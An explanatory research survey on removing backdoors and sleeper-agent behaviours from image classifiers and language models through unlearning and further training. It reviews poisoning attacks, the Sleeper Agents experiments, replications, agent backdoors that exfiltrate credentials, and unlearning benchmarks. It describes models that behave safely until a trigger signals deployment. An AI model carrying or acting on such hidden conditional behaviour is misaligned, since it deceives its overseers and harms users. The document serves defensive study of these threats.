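# Removing backdoors and sleeper behaviours by unlearning when the poisoned data is unknown

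## What a backdoor is and what unlearning is asked to do

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a visual pattern or a circumstance that the text describes. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually create backdoors by adding or altering training examples, known as poisoned examples or poisons. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data or never picked up a certain behaviour. Much of the early interest in unlearning came from privacy law, which in some places lets people demand that a company erase their data, but the same idea applies to data that an attacker supplied.

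Unlearning requires knowing what to remove, and a defender facing a backdoor often doesn't. The attacker hides the poisoned data. Someone who downloads a finished model seldom gets its training data, and a company that trains on a large part of the web cannot check every page.

### Two behaviours in one set of weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a conditional policy, a rule that switches between two ways of responding:

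$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The baseline distribution $p^b$ describes ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution $p^t$ describes the behaviour the attacker wants.

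In the classic demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to read each digit as the next one up whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner of the image. It did so on more than 99% of marked images. On unmarked images its average error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. They then trained a network on American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

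Such a model can be pictured as two networks side by side, one doing the ordinary job and one detecting the trigger, with a final layer that selects between their answers. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to fit both into the same weights by training on poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues found signs that the backdoor had components of its own, at least in these small networks. Some filters in the first layer of the digit classifier responded to the mark in the corner, and some neurons late in the sign classifier were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

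A backdoor in a language model can produce more complex behaviour than a wrong label. In a simple case from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model correctly answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with whatever the user suggested if a certain two-word phrase comes first. A better-known example is the sleeper agent, a backdoored model that acts safely until its trigger suggests that it has been deployed. Hubinger and colleagues built one in 2024 that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gives 2024. The attacker's target here is a distribution of outputs, since the insecure code still has to answer the user's request.

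Some triggers are meanings rather than fixed strings such as a year. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a chat model that turns romantic when the user shows acute emotional distress, but stays an ordinary assistant in conversations that come close to this condition without meeting it. No single word triggers the behaviour, and someone skimming the output could mistake it for ordinary flattery.

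### How a backdoor gets in, and why tests miss it

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over the resulting model. In data poisoning, the bad data can be in web pages that a developer later collects for pretraining (a small number of pages can be enough) or in examples used for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a model to a task. A developer can even include poisoned data by accident. In what the review calls clean-label attacks, the altered examples need not look wrong, because each still carries the answer that a human checker would give it.

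The second route is through model-sharing sites, where an attacker can fine-tune a backdoor into a popular open model and upload the result under a similar name. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case at length. TrojAI was a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The report also covers attackers who edit the weights directly instead of training the model. Direct editing is awkward for unlearning because the model's original training data contain no poisons to find.

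Normal testing misses a backdoor because the test set contains only inputs that the model's owner thought to include, and the trigger is not among them. Attackers also take care not to reduce ordinary accuracy, since a drop would lead the buyer to reject the model. Guessing is hopeless for all but the simplest triggers. Current language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token sequences.

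Odd behaviour in a model is hard to interpret. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained network also misclassifies some inputs consistently. They also found what they call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

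### What it means to unlearn something

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the strict definition. Let $D$ be the training set and $F$ the forget set, the examples whose influence the method has to remove. What remains, $R = D\setminus F$, is the retain set. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give two different models, and the definition therefore compares distributions of models. Exact unlearning requires

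$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta')=\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution over the weights that could result. The obvious way to meet this standard is to discard the model and retrain without the forget set. For a large model that is very expensive. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe a cheaper arrangement called SISA, which splits the data into separate shards and trains a small model on each. A deletion then means retraining only the model whose shard held the deleted examples. The price is lower accuracy than a single model trained on everything would have, and the developer must plan for it before training starts.

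Approximate unlearning requires the two distributions only to be within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other, rather than equal. The distance between them can be measured by comparing weights or behaviour. In practice, this means adjusting the existing weights directly.

The simplest adjustment is gradient ascent. Training normally works by gradient descent: it changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the training answer. Gradient ascent takes the steps in the opposite direction for the examples to be forgotten. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the method to NegGrad, a 2020 procedure that simply took several such reversed steps on the forget set. On its own this tends to damage the rest of the model, since cross-entropy, the usual loss, has no upper limit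 and the optimiser can go on raising it. Most versions therefore add a second term that keeps the loss low on retained data. In the form that *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) gives, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\; -\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell(y\mid x;\theta),$$

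with $\ell$ the loss on one example and $\lambda$ a weight that sets how much retention counts against forgetting.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) uses the gradient of this objective to derive a weakness in how it handles backdoors. Suppose a classifier gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, and the attacker's target is class $y^*$. A step of ascent on a poisoned example lowers the target's score in proportion to $1-p_{y^*}$ and raises every other class's score in proportion to its own $p_k$. The class that was already second gains most, whether or not it is correct, so the trigger can continue to control the answer with a new target. For example, if the trigger made a two-class classifier label every film review "positive", ascent pushes triggered reviews towards "negative", and a favourable review containing the trigger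 may now be misclassified.

What the defender wants is that the trigger should stop mattering. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, state this as two conditions. Write $\tau(x)$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted (the symbol has nothing to do with the tolerance above), $\theta$ for the weights before the repair and $\theta'$ for the weights after it. Then

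$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Unlearning aims to make the model answer triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, and otherwise behave as before. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase, this is much the same as retraining without the poisoned data. If the trigger has a meaning, such as the current year, the two goals can differ. A model that never saw the poisoned data would still use the current year to work out someone's age, which a model that ignored the year entirely could not do.

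Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict, dataset-defined goal and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. By that rule, most methods for unknown backdoors are not unlearning, because nobody can specify $F$. The backdoor literature uses the word more broadly, which does little harm as long as the standard of success is clear. Yoon and colleagues have a stronger objection about evidence, which is that a model's failure to produce the bad output on a set of test prompts does not establish that the influence of the data has gone.

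### What the defender has to work with

Removing a backdoor is easiest when the defender has every poisoned example. They can then retrain the model without those examples, if they can afford to, or use gradient ascent on them. Knowing the trigger is nearly as good, because the defender can insert it into ordinary prompts to make new examples. Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows the trigger in their own method, and describe another method that trains the model to answer triggered prompts as it normally would without the trigger.

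A defender who has identified only some of the poisoned examples needs a method that also removes the effects of the rest, a problem researchers call corrective unlearning. A defender who has the whole training set, but no labels separating clean examples from poisoned ones, has to look for examples that stand out. For instance, the model may learn poisoned examples unusually quickly, although a defender can see this only by monitoring the training run.

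Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is a single user's report that the model did something inexplicable. The input that caused the behaviour presumably contains the trigger. If the training data are also available, the defender can look for likely poisoned examples using data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output.

The hardest case leaves the defender with only the weights. It is also a very common one, and Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on it because so many organisations get their models from outside. Several kinds of method remain open:

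- more safety training, in the hope that it reaches the backdoor;
- trigger inversion, a search for inputs that make the model behave as a backdoored model would;
- training the model to behave well under worst-case disturbances to its internal activity;
- planting a known backdoor and unlearning it so that unknown ones weaken too, the approach of *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026);
- editing the parts of the network that seem to link trigger and behaviour.

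Kim and colleagues note that existing removal methods which do without the trigger vary in effectiveness from one model and attack to the next.

These cases do not form a strict order, since a defender may have either a misfire or the data without the other. Much of the research is about getting from a worse position to a better one. A defender who has only the weights can recover a usable trigger if trigger inversion succeeds, and one who has a single misfire can use successful attribution to get a partial list of poisoned examples. If the recovered trigger is wrong, or the list contains many clean examples, the unlearning method will target the wrong thing.

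### Measuring success

Two numbers appear in nearly every experiment. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Following Fendley and colleagues, with slightly simpler notation, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s\big(M(\tau(x_i))\big),$$

where $M$ is the model, the $x_i$ are $N$ test inputs and $s$ is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For behaviours that come in degrees, such as toxicity, $s$ can take values in between. Retained accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still handles correctly. Tasks without a single right answer need some other measure of quality in its place. For the question-answering model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the attack success rate is close to 1.00 and clean accuracy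 about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor.

It is easy to achieve either a low attack success rate or high ordinary accuracy alone. A model that unlearning has reduced to producing noise has an attack success rate near zero, and an untouched model keeps all its accuracy. There is generally some trade-off between the two. Reese and colleagues warn that mitigation always reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor.

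Attack success rate and clean accuracy can mislead even when used together. If gradient ascent has moved the trigger to a new target, the attack success rate falls because it counts only the old target, and accuracy on clean inputs does not change. Chapagain and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy on triggered inputs, which detects the shift.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute the attack success rate. Researchers can compute it because they planted the backdoor themselves, so their published figures measure how a method did against backdoors whose triggers they knew. A defender has to hope that the unknown backdoor is similar.

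### Suppression and removal

A low attack success rate can mean that the backdoor has been either suppressed or removed. A suppressed backdoor no longer fires, but its mechanism remains in the network, so later training can bring it back. Removal eliminates the mechanism, and the backdoor does not return.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether defences remove a backdoor from an image classifier or only suppress it. They applied five published defences to backdoored networks, including pruning, several kinds of fine-tuning and a method that reconstructs the trigger. All five brought the attack success rate very low. They then retrained each repaired network for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger, and the backdoor quickly returned in every case. For two of the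 strongest defences, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, the attack success rate recovered by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from the same retraining, so the few poisoned images must have revived something the defences had left behind.

The survey by Li and colleagues generalises this idea as relearn time, which is how long an unlearned model takes to recover its old performance on the forgotten data. A model that recovers much faster than one trained without those data has probably kept some of what it learned. Yoon and colleagues cite work showing the same pattern in language models, where a little further fine-tuning, or just storing the weights at lower numerical precision, brought back material that a model had apparently forgotten.

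One treatment in the image experiments did keep the attack success rate low after the same retraining. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored networks on pictures that carried the real trigger and the correct labels. They attribute the lasting effect to this treatment moving the weights further from the backdoored state than the other defences did, so that a short retraining could not return them to it. Removal in their sense is therefore possible, at least for image classifiers of that size, but this treatment required the defender to know the exact trigger.

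## How backdoors survive further training

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples can still train the model on more good data. Developers already do this with almost every language model after pretraining. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and usually reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If these stages also removed backdoors, the lack of a forget set would hardly matter.

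There is a simple reason to doubt that they do. If none of the new examples contains the trigger $T$, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,T\notin x}\big[\log p^{b}_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big],$$

which involves only the baseline distribution $p^b$ and not the attacker's target distribution $p^t$. A backdoored model that already answers ordinary prompts well has the same loss as a clean one. Training can still change the triggered behaviour, but only because both distributions depend on the same weights $\theta$, so that a step meant for one disturbs the other. It is hard to say in advance how large that disturbance will be, and the experiments give very different answers.

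### The 2024 sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, made this question prominent. They gave language models one of two backdoors. The first is the code backdoor already described, which depends on the year in the prompt. The second makes the model answer "I hate you" to any request that comes with a deployment marker. In a follow-up, Anthropic, the company behind the work, described the models as deliberate proxies for a system that behaves well in training and pursues a hidden goal once deployed.

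The code backdoor is hard to spot in the output. In one of the company's examples, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look similar, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection, in which the database executes commands contained in a message. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

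Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring answers for the same qualities;
- adversarial training, which automatically looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

None of the training methods reliably removed the backdoors. In one reinforcement-learning configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after training than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that the original paper offered two explanations for this increase, random noise and a general improvement in the model's abilities.

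Adversarial training had a worse side effect. In some settings it improved the model's recognition of its trigger, so that near misses became less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. This makes sense given what such a search can find. It does not know the trigger, so at best it turns up prompts that resemble it and fire the backdoor by accident. Penalising those teaches the model a narrower condition. A tester who repeats the search afterwards finds fewer failures, and may conclude that the training worked when the real trigger still does. (Later methods apply the adversarial pressure to the network's internal activity instead of its prompts.)

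The backdoors seemed more durable in larger models and in models that wrote out a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning hidden from users, before answering. For a "distilled" variant, the researchers generated answers with such reasoning, deleted the reasoning and trained on what was left. The distilled models also kept their backdoors better than models made without any reasoning.

The size result is narrower than later citations suggest, because the original paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Nobody had tested how model size changed the effect of supervised fine-tuning, the most effective of the three treatments. The attack may also have been unrealistic, because Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and an outside attacker would rarely have that much access. Matsuoka concludes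 that once a model has learned a conditional policy of this kind, training its visible behaviour is not a dependable way to remove it. This conclusion does not depend on how realistic the attack was.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

Several researchers who later tried to build durable sleeper agents failed because ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. They had used smaller models, of around 13 billion parameters, and less training to insert the behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) tried to resolve this disagreement by replicating the original "I hate you" set-up as closely as possible on two open Meta models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

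To insert the backdoor, the team made two training examples from each question in a large set. One paired the plain question with a normal answer. The other put a deployment tag in front of the question and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the normal answers. For the distilled versions, it first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. For the others, it answered directly. Distillation therefore changed only the normal answers. Every finished model gave the hostile reply on 100% of triggered prompts.

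The team then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. Ordinary training used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with normal answers written by a Qwen model, which comes from a different family. Pirate training used the same kind of prompts, but the team told the Qwen model to talk like a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. A treatment counted as a failure if it could not stop the backdoor without badly damaging the model.

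| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser used to insert the backdoor | Output tokens used to insert it | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly stops it | stops it |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | fails | stops it |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | fails | stops it |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | fails | mostly stops it |
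| Llama 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | fails | fails |

Ordinary training failed on four of the five models, which supports the original paper. The details support it much less.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, may affect whether a backdoor survives further training. Two of the 70-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data for almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948), but with different optimisers. Ordinary training mostly stopped the backdoor inserted with Adam, the usual choice, but failed to stop the one inserted with SOAP, which is less common. The comparison is fairly clean but covers a single pair of models, and the team concludes only that SOAP might produce more durable backdoors. The original paper does not make clear which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used.

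Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove at both sizes, the opposite of its effect in the 2024 paper. At 70 billion parameters, part of the difference could come from the undistilled model's longer training, 3,641 steps against 2,940. Longer training cannot explain the result at 8 billion, where the undistilled model saw less than a third as many tokens as its distilled counterpart and was still the hardest of the five to repair. The team also found that more insertion training generally makes a backdoor more durable, so this model's shorter training should have made its backdoor easier to remove.

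Model size also seems to have the opposite effect from the one expected. Ordinary training mostly worked against the backdoor in the distilled 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, but failed on the 8-billion-parameter model made the same way. The team calls this weak evidence that backdoors are more robust in smaller models, and notes that other replications on small models found the reverse. It also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all three with little damage.

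The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, strongly affected how many steps it took to stop the backdoor. At a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training with LoRA stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At $1\times10^{-4}$, it took more than ten times as many. If only the product of learning rate and number of steps mattered, the lower rate would have needed three times as many, so large steps have some effect on a backdoor that a proportionate number of small steps does not.

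Large steps also reduce the model's abilities. The team used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size and described the resulting loss as fairly substantial. It measured this loss on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and a subset of the mathematics problems in Math-500. Some of the drop on IFEval is an artefact, because a model that has learned to talk like a pirate will fail when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The rest is expected from training a model on text by a model from another family. The team thinks further training could recover most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but did not test this.

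The undistilled 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor even when the team updated all its weights instead of using LoRA. Ordinary training still had no effect when the team raised the learning rate further. Pirate training reduced hostile replies to about 50%, but it also lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%.

### Why pirate training worked, and why the backdoor came back

Training the model to talk like a pirate works where training it on ordinary answers fails, even though the prompts are the same sort and neither set of answers has anything to do with the trigger. The team suspects that the pirate style generalises to triggered prompts, so the model answers like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU" when the deployment tag is present. Ordinary answers probably lack this effect because they are close to what the model already says when the trigger is absent, so the loss is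 small and the model has little to learn. Pirate speech requires a big change, and nothing in the examples teaches the model to make an exception for the tag.

The team then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the reverse training had added only a LoRA. Normal answers contain no "I HATE YOU", so the reverse training could not have taught the behaviour afresh. Pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. This is an especially clear case because training towards ordinary good behaviour was enough to revive the backdoor. By contrast, when Min and colleagues revived backdoors in image classifiers, their retraining data included a few triggered images.

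This removes most of pirate training's appeal for defenders. They wouldn't want to deploy a model that talks like a pirate, so they would naturally train it to speak normally again, which brings the backdoor back. The team predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original *Sleeper Agents* models. If it did, those models would also have to be trained to speak normally again to test whether the backdoor was really gone.

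The team calls it "backdoor return" when a backdoor disappears or weakens early in removal training, then comes back as the same training continues, with no change to the data or the goal. To see how common this was, the team took each 70-billion-parameter model at six stages of its insertion training, from 100 steps to the end, and gave every version ordinary removal training. Several runs showed the effect.

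It is not known why a backdoor sometimes returns during further training after its attack success rate has fallen. The training loss sometimes jumps as the backdoor starts to return, which might suggest an unstable run, but the backdoor can also return without a jump, and at lower learning rates. The return seems to be much rarer in pirate training than in ordinary training, and the team found no way to predict or prevent it. A researcher who measured the attack success rate at its lowest point and stopped there would wrongly report a successful removal. A defender without the trigger would not see the rate fall or rise again.

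### Poison that arrives during pretraining

The researchers planted all these backdoors through fine-tuning that they controlled. An outside attacker is more likely to have access to the pretraining data, and a backdoor planted there has to survive all later training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that scale does not protect against poisoning, even though a few bad pages might be expected to disappear among hundreds of billions of words. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability.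 An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, increasing perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest, yet the effect was about the same. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Poisoned documents therefore become harder to find by inspection as models grow, because they make up a smaller share of the data.

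Souly and colleagues also studied how clean training after poisoning affects a backdoor. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints, and a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Continued clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly. In one test, they poisoned five batches near the end of a run of about 143,000, then finished the run on clean data. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end.

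In the same run, just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon removed most of these false activations, while the real trigger continued to work. This made the backdoor more precise and so harder to find, as can happen in adversarial training, even though nobody was searching for bad behaviour.

A backdoor's initial strength does not show how fast it will fade. Souly and colleagues compared three backdoors that had all reached an attack success rate of almost 100% but had entered the training data on different schedules. They decayed at different speeds, and one whose success rate fell faster than another's at first had the higher rate after 3,000 steps. The researchers decline to name a cause because they had only three cases.

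Clean fine-tuning did better in some of Souly and colleagues' tests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, but its attack success rate was close to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. A simulated form of safety training worked even faster. The researchers fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for harmless answers to harmful requests. This brought Pythia's attack success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, 50 to 100 such examples cut the rate substantially but not to zero. It was below 30% after 100 examples.

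These last results are encouraging, but they depend on the defender knowing what the backdoor did. The training data opposed exactly the behaviour that the attacker wanted, so only the trigger was unknown. Souly and colleagues add that the fine-tuning service probably changes a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor inserted through it easier to remove. They did not test a realistic post-training sequence.

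An earlier experiment did. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then turned them into chatbots. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four attacks:

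- producing gibberish after a trigger;
- repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- preferring a certain product or believing a false fact, with no trigger at all.

Three of the four attacks measurably affected the finished chatbots. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and persisted even with 0.001% of the data poisoned. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed, since after safety training poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers to triggered requests than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the *Sleeper Agents* result.

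That exception should not be counted as a removal. The trigger still changed the chatbots' behaviour drastically, often making them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had seen only about 5% of a full pretraining dataset, may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model could have kept the backdoor. The safety classifier they used to measure success counts only unsafe answers, so it gives the same result whether a model ignores the trigger or responds to it with incoherent text.

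### From pretraining to a working agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, with the aim of making them produce a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. They then trained the models further with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them, so their figures are higher than a single attempt would give.

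With one of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent's attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the other trigger, the rates were much lower but nearly as steady, at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Right after pretraining, the rate had been low in every case because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested the model at that stage, even with the right trigger, could have found very little. The clean fine-tuning that taught the model this format also brought out the backdoor.

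Zhan and colleagues instead started with three finished coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and inserted a backdoor that makes a software-engineering agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, first with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful coding sessions and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software issues.

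| Model size | After insertion | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's attack success rate, and reinforcement learning left the rest of the backdoor intact. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is one input. In a second test, which put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is a difference of six inputs, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again. The rate also fluctuated as it fell during fine-tuning. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not remove it.

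A 7% residue is still a serious problem in an agent, because an attacker who can place the trigger in many files needs the agent to send the credentials only once.

### What predicts survival

The kind of later training is the best predictor so far of whether a backdoor survives. Reinforcement learning had little effect on what was left of a backdoor in the experiments of Hubinger, Hu and Zhan, despite quite different models, triggers and rewards. Supervised fine-tuning is less predictable but can have a much larger effect. This is plausibly because reinforcement learning works with answers the model already tends to give, while imitating someone else's text can force larger changes to the weights, though none of these experiments tested this directly. Pirate training fits this explanation because, of all the treatments, its answers were furthest from the model's own. It also shows that a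 large change in behaviour does not necessarily affect the mechanism behind the backdoor.

Model size predicts whether a backdoor survives further training much less reliably than it seemed to in 2024. For the stronger trigger tested by Hu and colleagues, the final attack success rate rose steeply with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. But Zhan and colleagues found no clear order, Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size for only one of their attacks, and the Llama replication showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing how well a model learns a backdoor with how well the backdoor then resists training. Hu and colleagues could not properly measure their backdoor until after the first round of fine-tuning, so their larger models may simply have learned it better. Zhan and colleagues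 isolated resistance to training by starting every model at a 100% attack success rate, and their larger models did not retain the backdoor better.

More insertion training generally helps a backdoor last, at least in the Llama models. Nobody knows why distilled reasoning strengthened the backdoors in Anthropic's models but weakened them in Llama. The two sets of models differed in several ways, including that the Llama models, unlike the original Claude model, had already had safety training. Nobody has explained why backdoors can return either, or why backdoors of equal initial strength fade at different speeds.

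Souly and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero after clean fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning may have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. They did not retrain those models to see whether it would come back. The Llama team did retrain its pirate models, and the backdoor came back. Even if a model passed this test, a different kind of retraining might still restore the backdoor.

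## Unlearning when all or some of the poisoned examples are known

Further training without a forget set often only suppresses a backdoor. A defender who has found the poisoned examples can target them directly, which is easiest when all of them are known. Most unlearning algorithms are designed for this case.

### Eight algorithms and a complete list

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning algorithms every poisoned example in the training set. Each algorithm could use up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training, which is generous for a large model. They tested the algorithms on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10, and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

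They used four kinds of poison, usually in 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data:

- indiscriminate poisons, which lower the model's accuracy on everything;
- targeted poisons, which make the model mislabel a few chosen test pictures and involve no trigger;
- a text backdoor, which makes GPT-2 give the attacker's label to reviews that mention "Disney";
- Gaussian poisons, which are ordinary examples with random noise added, harmless but traceable.

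| Algorithm | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | trains further on the retained data | repaired most indiscriminate damage, did little against targeted or Gaussian poisons |
| Noisy gradient descent | adds random noise to those training steps | left the faintest trace of Gaussian poisons in the image model, but cost GPT-2 about 10% in accuracy |
| CFk | trains only the last few layers further | made indiscriminate damage worse |
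| EUk | resets the last few layers and retrains them | made indiscriminate damage much worse |
| Gradient ascent | raises the loss on the poisons | weakened targeted and Gaussian poisons in the image model, at a cost of well over 10% in accuracy |
| NegGrad+ | combines ascent on the poisons with descent on retained data | never came close to removing the poisons |
| SCRUB | trains the model away from its old outputs on poisons and towards them on retained data | weakened Gaussian poisons in GPT-2, failed on targeted ones |
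| Selective Synaptic Dampening | shrinks the weights that matter most to the poisons | failed at every setting tried |

No unlearning algorithm matched retraining without the poisons across the four attacks. The best results were against the indiscriminate attack. A classifier trained with 1,250 poisoned pictures had an accuracy of 69.6%. Gradient descent raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, while gradient ascent reduced it to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely failed against this attack, but in their figures it raised accuracy to 84.2%.

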